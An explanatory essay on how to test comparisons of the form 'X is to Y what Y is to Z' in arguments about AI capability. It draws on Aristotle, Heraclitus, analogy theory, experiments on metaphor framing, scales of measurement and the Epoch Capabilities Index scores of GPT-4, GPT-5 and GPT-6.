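# Comparisons of the form "X is to Y what Y is to Z" in arguments about AI capability, and how to test them

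## What "X is to Y what Y is to Z" says

A three-term comparison is a claim of the form "X is to Y what Y is to Z". An example from arguments about artificial intelligence is "a language model is to a bash script what a bash script is to a single command". A sceptic can use that sentence to argue that language models are more automation and nothing new in kind, while an enthusiast can use it to argue that they are a large advance, since scripts were a large advance on typing commands one at a time.

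A command is a short line of text that makes a computer do one thing. Typing `ls` lists the files in a folder. A shell is a program that reads and runs commands, and Bash is a common shell on Unix and Linux machines. A bash script is a text file of commands for Bash to run. It can contain conditions and loops, so ten lines may be enough to go through a thousand photographs, shrink the large ones and skip the rest. Usually a person writes the script, though a program can write one too. The shell follows the lines exactly as written, so the script fails if somebody has since renamed the photograph folder and no line handles that case.

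A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. The network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, billions in large models. During training, a program runs the calculation on an enormous body of writing and adjusts the numbers so that the network gives a higher probability to the text that actually came next. To produce text, the model computes a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and use tools. To use a tool, the model writes a command, the software runs it, and the output goes back to the model as more text. For example, the model can write a bash script and have a shell run it.

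The sentence about models and scripts names three things but not the relation between them. A script bundles many commands together, saves typing, runs while nobody is watching, and consists only of commands. Any of these could be the shared relation, the one supposed to hold both between X and Y and between Y and Z, and they lead to quite different views of language models.

### Likenesses, four-term analogies and three-term comparisons

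The simplest comparison is a likeness, "A is like B," which requires only that A and B share some features. For example, a language model is like a bash script in that both run on a computer, both involve text, and both can delete a folder that someone wanted to keep.

A four-term analogy (A is to B as C is to D) compares relations. The psychologist Dedre Gentner's *Analogy* (2025) defines analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. Early psychological work used puzzles such as "horse is to donkey as wolf is to what?" Gentner reports a 1973 finding by Rumelhart and Abrahamsen that people would answer "fox", because a fox is to a wolf roughly what a donkey is to a horse. People can give this answer without thinking that a horse is like a wolf.

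In a three-term comparison, the middle term, Y, appears twice, as the lower member of one pair and the upper member of the other. In the example, the script is below the model in the first pair and above the command in the second. Y therefore has to be the kind of thing that can stand at either end of the relation, whereas the two pairs of a four-term analogy can come from unrelated subjects. The form also suggests a series, so someone who has accepted two steps will find a third easy to imagine, whether or not it exists.

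### Greek proportions and the sayings about gods and apes

The form began with quantities. Greek mathematicians worked with continued proportions, in which a : b = b : c, as when 18 is to 6 as 6 is to 2. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls these proportions continuous and those with four separate terms discrete. His example of a continuous proportion is a line A that is to a line B as B is to a line C. He holds that any proportion involves at least four terms, and that a continuous one has four because its middle term is counted twice.

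Aristotle needed the distinction to explain fair distribution. On his view, a distribution is just when the ratio between two people equals the ratio between their shares, so that someone with twice the merit receives twice as much. This proportion has to be discrete, because no single term can stand for both a person and a thing. The same reasoning applies to comparisons in words. Before asking whether a three-term comparison is true, one can ask whether its middle term can fill both places.

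Aristotle also saw that the form leaves open how its terms are measured. Everyone agrees that shares should follow merit, he writes, but democrats measure merit by free status, oligarchs by wealth or noble birth, and aristocrats by excellence. So they could all accept the same proportion and still hand out different shares.

The best-known early use of the pattern for something other than quantities is attributed to Heraclitus, a philosopher from Ephesus who was active around 500 BCE. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heraclitus*, he probably wrote a single book, of which a little over a hundred fragments survive. One of them, in Kahn's translation (*The Art and Thought of Heraclitus*, 1979), reads: "A man is found foolish by a god as a child by a man."

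Two more sayings, about apes, come from *Hippias Major* (Fowler's translation, 1926), a dialogue traditionally attributed to Plato. Socrates credits Heraclitus with saying that the most beautiful ape is ugly beside a human being. An imagined questioner then brings up the second saying, that the wisest of men will look like an ape beside a god. Just before that, the questioner asks whether maidens will not fare the same way beside gods as pots do beside maidens. This is a complete three-term comparison, with gods at the top, maidens in the middle, and pots at the bottom.

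In 1938 the classicist Hermann Fränkel argued that such sayings share the pattern of a geometric proportion, in which man stands to god as the child or the ape stands to man. He apologised for the mathematical language, but Kahn thinks he had no need to, since "ratio" is one of the basic senses of *logos*, Heraclitus's favourite word. Kahn finds the same structure implicit in several other fragments. For example, the sleeper is to the waking man as the waking man is to someone with insight, and the deaf man is to the man of ordinary hearing as that man is to someone who grasps the *logos*. Kahn also points to an older form of the thought in the poet Semonides, who wrote that people live from day to day like cattle, understanding nothing. This likeness between people and cattle becomes a proportion once the gods are added above people.

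According to Fränkel, Heraclitus used the pattern to convey something foreign to his audience, divine wisdom, by extrapolating from a contrast they knew well. He also implied that the familiar contrast is almost nothing beside the new one. These two points are compatible because equal ratios can span very different distances. In 10,000 : 100 = 100 : 1, the distance from 1 to 100 is less than one per cent of the distance from 1 to 10,000. Whether wisdom comes in amounts that behave like this is a separate question, which also arises for the modern version, where superintelligence takes the god's place above humans and chimpanzees.

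The original wording of the sayings is uncertain. Kahn accepts only the child saying as recognisably a literal quotation. Its first two Greek words can mean either "man foolish" or "man, a child", a compression typical of Heraclitus's prose. The ape sayings are harder to judge. Because *Hippias Major* is about beauty, its author had a motive to introduce beauty and, with it, perhaps the ape. Some editors therefore regard the passage as an imaginative paraphrase of the child saying. Kahn doubts that Plato wrote the dialogue, but he thinks its author was careful enough to have cited Heraclitus correctly, and he finds a separate remark about apes at least as plausible. If the sceptical editors are right, Fränkel's pattern appears openly in only one authentic saying. The form is ancient either way, because the dialogue itself contains it.

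### Source, target and the two-column table

Someone arguing by analogy starts with a known case, the source, and draws a conclusion about another case, the target. (Gentner and other psychologists call the source the "base".) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form of the argument: the source is similar to the target in certain known respects; the source has some further feature; therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it. The premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it, and the support can be anywhere from strong to very weak.

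A small example is the case that the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid made in 1785 for life on other planets. Reid noted that the planets, like the Earth, all orbit the sun and receive its light, that several have moons, and that all turn on an axis. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" that they too might have inhabitants. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse set arguments of this kind out in two columns, in a book of 1966. Laid out her way, with Mars as the target and one known difference included, Reid's argument looks like this:

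| | Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarities | orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| | has a moon | has moons |
| | turns on its axis | turns on its axis |
| | is subject to gravity | is subject to gravity |
| Known difference | nearer the sun | about half as far again from the sun |
| Inferred similarity | supports life | may support life |

(The second row flatters Reid a little. Astronomers first saw the moons of Mars in 1877, and Reid had claimed only that several planets have moons.)

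In 1921, John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities between source and target the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists a neutral analogy, which covers facts about the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. An argument by analogy infers that one of these uncertain features is also present in the target. That feature, which is life in Reid's argument, can be called the projected feature.

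Hesse calls the relations across the table horizontal and those down a single column vertical. Horizontal relations are the similarities and differences between the two cases. Vertical relations connect the features of one case with each other, for instance as cause and effect. The horizontal relations in Reid's table are very convincing, but the vertical relations in the Earth's column are much less so, because little in the column explains why a planet that orbits, turns and has weight should have life. The Moon also does all of these things and has no life. The rules for judging analogies mainly concern how much the vertical relations matter and which ones an argument needs.

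A three-term comparison fits the same table if each column stands for a pair. The source is the script and the command, and the target is the model and the script. Scripts therefore appear in both columns, as the upper member of the source pair and the lower member of the target pair. So a mistaken belief about scripts can damage both sides of the comparison, whereas a mistaken belief about Mars would have damaged only one side of Reid's.

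### Illustrating, suggesting and supporting

How much this matters depends on what the comparison is used for. A teacher who explains electric current as water flowing through a pipe is using the comparison as an illustration. It only has to give the class a usable picture, because the teacher knows about current from other sources and can correct the picture where it misleads them.

Other comparisons serve to suggest a hypothesis worth testing. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was trying out synthetic compounds against spasms. The compounds had a chemical structure similar to morphine's, and one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect that researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that it might kill pain as well. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally humans bore him out, and from then on the case for meperidine rested on the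 tests. Darwin described his analogy between the breeding of domestic animals and natural selection in a similar spirit, in a letter of 1860. It made the hypothesis probable "in some very slight degree", he wrote, and he went on to see whether the hypothesis explained the facts. (Some historians dispute that this was how he really reasoned.)

A suggestion can still do harm if people hold on to it for too long. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and searched the light that atoms emit for the patterns of a vibrating fork. The analogy focused their search, but it also drew their attention away from other possibilities. Quantum mechanics later provided an entirely different kind of explanation.

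The remaining use is to support a conclusion, and the comparison can sometimes support it strongly. Engineers have predicted the stresses in a planned structure from water moving through a system of pipes, because the same equations govern both, within the limits of idealisation. Archaeologists sometimes have little other evidence. They worked out the probable meaning of marks on ancient Moche pots in Peru from the marks that living Peruvian potters use to show whose pot is whose. Reid's argument is one of the weaker examples. But in each case someone offers the source as a reason to believe something about the target, and only this use needs the full set of tests.

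The ease with which a comparison comes to mind is weak evidence that it is a good one. Gentner describes an experiment that Trench and Minervino published in 2015, in which people had to come up with a persuasive analogy for a given scenario. Each scenario matched the underlying story of a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, but only some also resembled the film on the surface. When the surface matched, 70 per cent of people used the film, compared with 30 per cent when it did not. A language model working on a computer looks a lot like a bash script on the surface, since both can fill the same terminal window with the same commands, and that resemblance may be enough to make someone who is thinking about one think of the other.

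Speakers can also shift from one use to another without changing a word, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that discovery and justification are not always easy to separate. One way to tell which use a speaker is making is to delete the comparison and see what is left. The measurements of electric current remain without the water pipe, and meperidine would kill pain even if nobody had ever thought of morphine. But if someone's only ground for saying that a language model understands nothing is that models are to scripts what scripts are to commands, and scripts understand nothing, then the claim has no support without the comparison.

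## Turning the comparison into an argument

People who support a conclusion with a three-term comparison usually leave most of the argument unspoken. Writing it out takes five steps:

1. Name the conclusion, including how strongly the speaker means it.
2. Name the three terms exactly enough that two readers would pick out the same things.
3. State the shared relation as a phrase that could be false.
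4. State the projected feature.
5. Supply the missing premise, which connects the shared relation to the projected feature.

The conclusion comes first because it is tempting to adjust it later to fit whatever the comparison supports. "It's just automation" is too vague to test until someone says what would be true of the system if it were right. The strength of the conclusion matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that calling a hypothesis plausible can mean either that it is probable to some degree or that it has passed a first screening and deserves investigation. In 1769 Joseph Priestley observed that a hollow charged sphere has no electrical influence inside it, much as a hollow sphere of uniform density exerts no gravity inside. He suggested that electrical forces might therefore weaken with the square of the distance, as gravity does. The analogy only had to pick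 out this law as worth investigating from the many that nobody had yet ruled out. Saying that language models understand nothing is a much stronger claim than saying that a hypothesis deserves investigation.

The third step rules out phrases such as "is more advanced than", which fit almost any two things that people rank. A usable phrase is specific enough that one can describe a discovery that would refute it. It should also leave the conclusion open. "Knows more than" would assume the enthusiast's conclusion, and "mindlessly automates" would assume the sceptic's. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the habit of describing AI systems in human terms, gives "the AI system's output contains that answer" as a more careful wording of "the AI system knows the answer".

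Courts are good at the fifth step. In a 1932 case described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill from a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The court stated a general principle that a manufacturer owes reasonable care when a product could foreseeably harm consumers who have no chance to examine it first. A later court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair made a lift collapse. The principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. All three cases involve an injury and something defective, so without the stated principle it would be hard to say why the crane case is different.

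### Version A, line by line

The three versions of the bash comparison used here are exercises, and none of the writers quoted below proposed them in this form. Version A is "A language model is to a bash script what a bash script is to a single command, so it too lacks understanding."

The conclusion is that today's language models do not understand the requests they carry out. The speaker states this flatly, so it would be too weak to read it as a possibility worth investigating. "Understand" might mean being able to serve the purpose of a request when circumstances change, for example by looking for the photographs after somebody has renamed their folder, or it might mean having some conscious grasp of the request. The speaker has to choose between these meanings because the evidence for and against each is quite different.

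"Language model" can mean the network alone or the network together with the software that runs its commands. A script also needs a shell to run it, so it is fairer to compare a model plus its tools to a script plus its shell. The third term is a single command, such as `ls`.

Several phrases could serve as the shared relation. "Consists of" holds between scripts and commands but not between models and scripts. "Is more powerful than" holds at both steps but has no obvious bearing on understanding. A better candidate is "does in one go what a person would otherwise do with several of". A script does in one go what a person would otherwise do by typing several commands, and a model can do in one go what a person would otherwise do by writing and running several scripts. This claim would be false if models could not manage such jobs, and it doesn't cover jobs that nobody ever did with scripts,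 such as comforting a friend.

The source and target are both pairs, so the projected feature has to describe a pair. In this case, the feature is that the step from command to script added no understanding. The argument projects this onto the step from script to model. Since scripts had no understanding, models would have none either.

The argument needs a premise such as "whenever one thing does in one step what a person would otherwise use several of another thing to do, the first has no understanding that the second lacks". With that premise, the conclusion follows necessarily, and anyone who doubts the conclusion knows which sentence to dispute. A speaker who finds the premise too strong may add "usually". The strict version is easier to test because a single exception refutes it, whereas testing the weaker version requires some idea of how common exceptions are.

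### Versions B and C

Version B is "A human is to a language model what a language model is to a bash script, so models fall far short." Version C is "The next system will be to today's models what they are to scripts, so expect a leap." The same five steps give the following:

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | a language model | a human | the next AI system |
| Y (middle term) | a bash script | a language model | today's language models |
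| Z | a single command | a bash script | bash scripts |
| Shared relation | does in one go what a person would otherwise do with several of | copes with many situations that defeat | takes far more computing power to create than |
| Projected feature | the step adds no understanding | the gap is very wide | the step brings a leap in ability |
| Missing premise | doing several jobs in one go never adds understanding | where this relation holds twice, the gaps are about equally wide | far more computing power always brings a leap in ability |
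| Conclusion | models understand nothing | models fall far short of humans | the next system will be far more able |

Version C differs from the other two because its X does not exist yet. Nobody can observe that the next system is far more able than today's, so a speaker who uses "is far more able than" as the shared relation has assumed the conclusion. The relation in the table avoids this problem, because a developer can know how much computing power is going into a system before anyone has used it. But the argument then depends on the link between computing power and ability, and a record of past language models would be better evidence about that link than a comparison with scripts.

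Versions B and C start from the same source pair, and both assume that models are far above scripts. B uses the size of that step to make models look limited, while C uses it to predict something greater. Version A, which like B is a sceptic's argument, treats the same step as adding nothing, at least in understanding. A sceptic who used both A and B would therefore be saying that the step from script to model adds nothing in one respect and is enormous in another. That position is consistent, but it needs two different relations, and "is to" can stand for either.

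The enthusiast's argument has the same three terms as version A and differs only in the projected feature, which could be "the step greatly increased what one person could get done in an afternoon". The comparison alone doesn't show which of the two features the speaker has in mind.

Simple comparisons leave the same gap. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that calling GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, a "library" draws attention to its dependence on information that people have accumulated. Calling it a "junior scientist" instead suggests understanding and initiative.

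### Two comparisons in print

George Mandis (2025) makes a comparison similar to version A in *AGI, elevators, and other thoughts I didn’t mean to publish*. Mandis doubts that he could recognise intelligence in a system with no tools, such as writing or speech, to act through. He compares such a system to a brain in a jar, and adds that "It's like anthropomorphizing Excel or a bash script, to some extent." It isn't clear whether "it" refers to seeing a mind in a system without tools or to the wider debate about human-level AI. Earlier in the essay, he describes scripts more positively, as one stage in a history that runs from changing single memory addresses to conversing with machines in ordinary language, and he expects the gains to outweigh whatever people lose.

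Halvar Flake's *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (2025), on the blog ADD / XOR / ROL, makes the other comparison, between a language model and a weather forecast. Flake describes a language model as a mathematical function for generating sequences of words. He finds wondering whether it will "wake up" as bewildering as asking a meteorologist whether a numerical weather calculation will. This comparison has only two terms, but the five steps still apply. The conclusion is that words like "consciousness" and "values" do not apply to language models. The shared feature is that both are functions a machine computes step by step, and the missing premise is that these words never apply to functions of that kind.

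When Flake made the point more briefly in an earlier discussion, somebody objected to that premise, replying that "a brain is just some proteins and currents". He answers that human thought is different because it involves hormones, an enormous stream of input and millions of years of harsh selection, and because people understand almost nothing about it. He adds that one can calculate the probability that a given model will produce a given sentence, but that he could not begin to do this for a person. Like version B, this places humans far above models, though Flake treats humans as a different kind of thing rather than the next step up.

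In a note also titled *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (2025), Bill Mill read the essay as a middle path between dismissing the models as random word generators and treating them as spiritual beings. Mill himself worried that people would start to trust them as oracles. Sean Goedecke, in *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs*, agrees with Flake that models map sequences to sequences and that brains are far more complex and harder to predict, but he still argues for using human terms. He and Flake disagree about what those facts imply for the choice of words, and the weather comparison leaves that inference unstated.

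### Choosing a reading

When a comparison allows several readings, it is better to ask the speaker which one they meant, if they are available. Otherwise, the charitable choice is the reading whose premises are most likely to be true while still giving the conclusion some support. That is why "consists of" and "is more powerful than" were dropped from version A. "Consists of" is false of models, and "is more powerful than" is true but doesn't support the conclusion.

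A charitable reading also keeps the speaker's hedges. Mandis wrote "to some extent", in an essay he says he published by accident and then left mostly unchanged. Attributing version A to him would add a second step he never mentioned and a firmer conclusion than his own, which would also make his argument easier to refute.

Flake may not have been arguing from the comparison at all. One way to tell is to apply the earlier test of deleting the comparison. Without the weather calculation, his essay still contains his description of the model and his contrast with human beings, so the weather sentence mostly illustrates a view he supports in other ways. Another test is to ask what the speaker would do if the comparison failed. If weather calculations turned out to work quite differently from language models, Flake could pick another calculation, but the defender of version A would need a new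 argument.

An illustration can still change what people believe, however, and they may not notice that it has.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on this are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in Addison, a fictional city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and "lurking" in its neighbourhoods, and half that it was a virus infecting the city and "plaguing" its neighbourhoods. The crime figures were the same in both versions. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Two coders who did not know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police and prisons, and social reform, such as better schools.

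In the beast group, 74 per cent of the proposals favoured enforcement, compared with 56 per cent in the virus group. When the researchers asked the students to underline the part of the report that had influenced them most, only 15 marked the metaphor, and most chose the statistics.

In a further experiment, a single word was enough to produce a difference. After reading "Crime is a beast", 71 per cent of people favoured enforcement, compared with 54 per cent after "Crime is a virus". The difference disappeared when people instead gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor, so the word had to describe crime to have an effect. In another experiment, the metaphor affected which issue people chose to investigate further when it appeared at the start of the report but not at the end. Thibodeau and Boroditsky took this as a sign that an early metaphor shapes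 how people interpret what they read next. They found a similar effect when people picked from a list of policies (*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, 2013).

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, then found no effect of the metaphor in any of four experiments, one in Dutch and three in English. They added a neutral version ("Crime is a problem") and, in two experiments, also asked for people's policy preferences before the reading. In those two, people moved towards enforcement after reading about crime, whichever version they had read. The first three experiments were too small to detect a small effect reliably, so the fourth had 1,026 participants.

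The reply, Thibodeau and Boroditsky's *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), reclassified one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes. Both teams had counted these as enforcement, but a new group of people who rated the policies in 2014 placed them closer to reform. Thibodeau and Boroditsky then reanalysed the largest of the four experiments together with a new one of their own. With the new coding, 34.0 per cent of the beast readers chose enforcement, against 29.6 per cent of the virus readers. The effect in the combined data had run in the opposite direction under the old coding. A result that changes sign when one answer is reclassified is weak support, even if there was a good reason for the change.

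Their other new experiment is more convincing because it left out the disputed policy. Of 521 people choosing between street patrols and education reform, 61.0 per cent of the beast readers and 53.4 per cent of the virus readers chose patrols. This 7.6-point gap is much smaller than the 18 points of the first experiment. It is also much smaller than the gap of almost 22 points between Republicans and Democrats in the same experiment, although the 2011 paper described the metaphor's effect as larger than the difference between the parties. The evidence that readers don't notice the influence held up somewhat better. Across the new experiments and the reanalysed one, about a third of readers could not recall the metaphor afterwards, and it affected their choices as much as it affected those of the other readers.

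A German replication by Christmann and Göhring (2016), *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, did little to settle the matter. With 115 participants, they found a statistically significant effect only when they excluded the quarter of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. The original procedure included such answers.

Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, combined 91 studies of political messages, with 34,783 participants, and found that metaphorical framing on average moved beliefs and attitudes in the direction of the message. The effect was larger when the metaphor shaped the reasoning of the whole message, as when a news report treats an election as a race, than when it lay in particular words. A ladder from commands to scripts to models is closer to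 the first kind, but none of the crime experiments tested anything like it.

### Machines, tools and companions

Experiments on descriptions of AI have begun to use stronger designs. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants give their views on AI before and after reading a packet that describes an AI system in human or non-human terms. Another group reads articles about severe, large-scale risks from AI. If those articles shift people's views and the human terms do not, the researchers can rule out the explanation that a single reading session was too short to change anyone's mind.

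Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, compared three ways of presenting language models to people without special knowledge of AI. They randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. One video explained how the models produce text, as one might explain how a machine works. Another presented the models as tools and covered the tasks they suit, and the third presented them as possible companions with agency and intentions. The videos shared a narrator, an introduction and a conclusion. All participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

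People who had watched the companion video rated the models' mental capacities higher than the other groups did, and a follow-up with 604 people nine months later had the same result. Some of this may be repetition, since viewers heard the models described as having intentions and then answered questions about intentions. The machine and tool videos did not change these ratings, but they did affect other attitudes, such as trust in what the models produce. The machine video's lack of effect on the ratings is a little surprising for version A, because a comparison with a simple mechanism might be expected to make people see less of a mind in a language model. In the follow-up, however, people who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on answers that were logically inconsistent.

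## Checking that the same relation holds twice

Some relations hold at both steps so easily that finding them there proves very little. The usual example is "is more complex than". A bicycle is more complex than a spoon and an airliner is more complex than a bicycle, so an airliner is to a bicycle what a bicycle is to a spoon. The comparison would still hold if the airliner were replaced by a car, or by a bicycle with one extra gear. Any three things in increasing order of complexity satisfy the relation at both steps, whether their levels of complexity are 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and a million.

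A comparison like this is true, but it only places X above Y. That is enough for some arguments, such as Version A, which only needs models to do in one go what a person would otherwise do with several scripts. The relative size of the two steps doesn't matter there. Version B needs steps of about equal size, because it infers how far models fall short of humans from how far scripts fall short of models. Checking that the steps are about equal requires a measure, and not every measure can support that claim.

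### What different scales allow

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales of measurement into types. Three of them matter here:

| Scale | What its numbers give | What "X is to Y what Y is to Z" can mean | X, if Z is 10 and Y is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | order only | X is above Y, and Y is above Z | anything above 20 |
| Interval | order and differences | X − Y = Y − Z, so X = 2Y − Z | 30 |
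| Ratio | order, differences and multiples | the same, or X / Y = Y / Z, so X = Y² / Z | 30 or 40 |

The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is ordinal. It ranks minerals by which scratches which, with topaz at 8, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10. Each is one place above the last, but by direct measurement diamond is roughly four times as hard as corundum, and corundum is only about twice as hard as topaz.

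Temperature in Celsius is on an interval scale. The steps from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 30 degrees are equal, and they remain equal in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. Ratios between temperatures do change, because they depend on each scale's arbitrary zero point. The series 10, 20, 40 doubles at each step in Celsius, but in Fahrenheit it is 50, 68, 104, which rises by a factor of 1.36 and then 1.53.

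On a ratio scale, such as length or duration, zero means none of the quantity, so both differences and ratios are meaningful. If the comparison means equal ratios, X is Y² / Z, which Greek mathematics calls the third proportional to Z and Y. The comparison could also mean equal differences, so the speaker has to say which they mean.

### Three programs and three measures

Someone who calls a language model more complex than a script might be thinking of the length of the code, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), or the amount of computation. These are rough figures for `ls`, the ten-line photograph script and a language model with ten billion parameters:

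| | `ls` | Photograph script | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1 | 10 | about 1,000 |
| Trained parameters | 0 | 0 | 10 billion |
| Operations in one use | about 1 million | about 600 billion | about 200 billion |

The thousand lines are a compact program for running the model. For the last row, suppose the script shrinks 500 photographs of 12 million pixels each and spends 100 operations on every pixel. The model needs about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it reads or writes, so a short exchange of ten tokens takes about 200 billion operations.

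The model has 100 times as many lines of code as the script, and the script has 10 times as many as the command, so the upper step is larger than the lower one. The script doesn't rank above the command in parameters, so the relation fails at the lower step. The script ranks highest in computation, but the model would rank above it in an exchange of more than thirty tokens. The counts also depend on what is included in each program. The common GNU version of `ls` has several thousand lines of source code, and counting them makes the command longer than the script that calls it.

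All three measures are ratio scales, so the ratios in each row are meaningful. The speaker should choose a row for its relevance to the conclusion, before seeing which one gives the steps they want. For example, the number of operations is relevant to a conclusion about electricity costs but has little bearing on whether a program understands a request.

### Keeping the middle term the same

Gentner lists one-to-one correspondence as one mark of a proper analogy, meaning that each part of one case has a single counterpart in the other. The script appears twice in the bash comparison, and it has to be the same thing both times.

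The middle term can easily change meaning between the two halves of the comparison. Next to a single command, "a bash script" tends to mean a script that a shell is running, perhaps on a thousand photographs. Next to a language model, it tends to mean the text file, which does nothing until somebody runs it. Both steps then look large, because the script is treated as running when compared with the command and as idle when compared with the model. One check is to replace the middle term in both halves with its full description, such as "a script together with the shell that runs it", and read them again.

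### GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-6

"GPT-6 is to GPT-5 what GPT-5 was to GPT-4" is a good claim to practise on, because all three models have scores on the same scale. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one number. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores 125.8. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scores 167.

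The first step, from 125.8 to 150.0, was 24.2 points. An equal second step would have taken GPT-6 to 174.2. The actual step was 17 points, about 70 per cent of the first, so the claim fails if it means progress per release. But the first step took 29 months and the second took 13, so the yearly rate rose from about 10 points to about 16. A sceptic who says the steps are getting smaller and an enthusiast who says progress is getting faster can both be right, because one is comparing gains per release and the other gains per year.

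Epoch AI dates a 90 per cent acceleration in the best score to April 2024, in the middle of the first step. It also finds that the best score has risen in a straight line, at 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. The average rate for the first step is therefore low mainly because it includes the slower months before that acceleration, so the two rates are poor evidence that progress sped up again after GPT-5.

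The scores are also less exact than their decimals suggest. Epoch fits all of them jointly, so new results can shift an old model's score. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166. Epoch's 90 per cent intervals are between about 3 and 10 points wide, depending on the model. Errors in Y's score matter most because the formula counts Y twice. If each of the three scores could independently be off by 2 points, the predicted shortfall could be off by about 5. The shortfall here is 7.2 points, so it is probably real, though not by a wide margin.

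The meaning of "GPT-5" can also shift between the two pairs. OpenAI released several models under that name, and Epoch AI gives the smallest, GPT-5 nano, a score of 140.85 at its high reasoning setting. Measured from nano, the step to GPT-6 Astra is about 26 points. Someone who used the full GPT-5 for the first pair and nano for the second would get steps of 24 and 26 points and could conclude that the claim was true. This can happen by accident if they remember the best GPT-5 from the launch charts and the smallest one from daily use.

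The top term's score can also change. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) ranks it as one of the top two models on Epoch's index. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the tracked frontier has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At that rate, the frontier would reach the score of 174.2 in early 2027, about eighteen months after GPT-5. If OpenAI is still calling its models GPT-6 by then, the claim may come true after all, so its truth may depend on how long OpenAI keeps the name.

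### Whether a point on the index is always the same size

Subtracting these scores assumes that a point means the same at 130 as at 160. Epoch AI says the scale is linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Whether that is right depends on how the index works.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They started from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (the index Epoch AI publishes now uses 41). Few models have taken all the same tests, but two models that share no test can still be compared through others that overlap with both. The method gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and chooses the values that best fit this formula:

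score of m on b = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its predicted score is 50 per cent. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 73 per cent, two units above 88 per cent, and three units above 95 per cent. The steps in capability are equal, but the gains in score shrink as the test gets too easy. The odds, which are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, multiply by about 2.7 with each step, going from 1 to 2.7 to 7.4 to 20. Equal differences on the index therefore multiply a model's predicted odds on any given benchmark by the same factor, wherever the model starts.

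The formula does not fix a zero or a unit. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set one benchmark, WinoGrande, to a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, while the published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5's score is 1.19 times GPT-4's on the index and 1.66 times GPT-4's on the paper's scale (2.65 against 1.60). Neither multiple is meaningful, because both depend on an arbitrary zero, as ratios of Celsius or Fahrenheit temperatures do. A third proportional would be meaningless for the same reason.

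A deeper difficulty is that the equal spacing comes from the formula. Suppose we replace every capability C with e^C, do the same to the difficulties, and rewrite the formula to match. Every predicted score stays the same, so the benchmark results fit both versions equally well, but GPT-4 is now at about 5 and GPT-5 at about 14. Equal steps on the old scale have become equal multiples on the new one, and the straight line of progress has become an exponential curve. Ho and colleagues chose their version largely because it was simple, which is a sensible reason to choose a formula but not evidence that ability itself has that spacing.

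Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that AI capability has no good y-axis at all. Statements such as "this model was a big leap" need an interval scale, on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, and in his view every available measure tracks something related to capability but not identical to it. This seems right about capability in general, but it is a weaker objection to narrower claims about benchmarks, because "GPT-6 improved its odds on these tests by less than GPT-5 did" has a clear meaning and can be checked.

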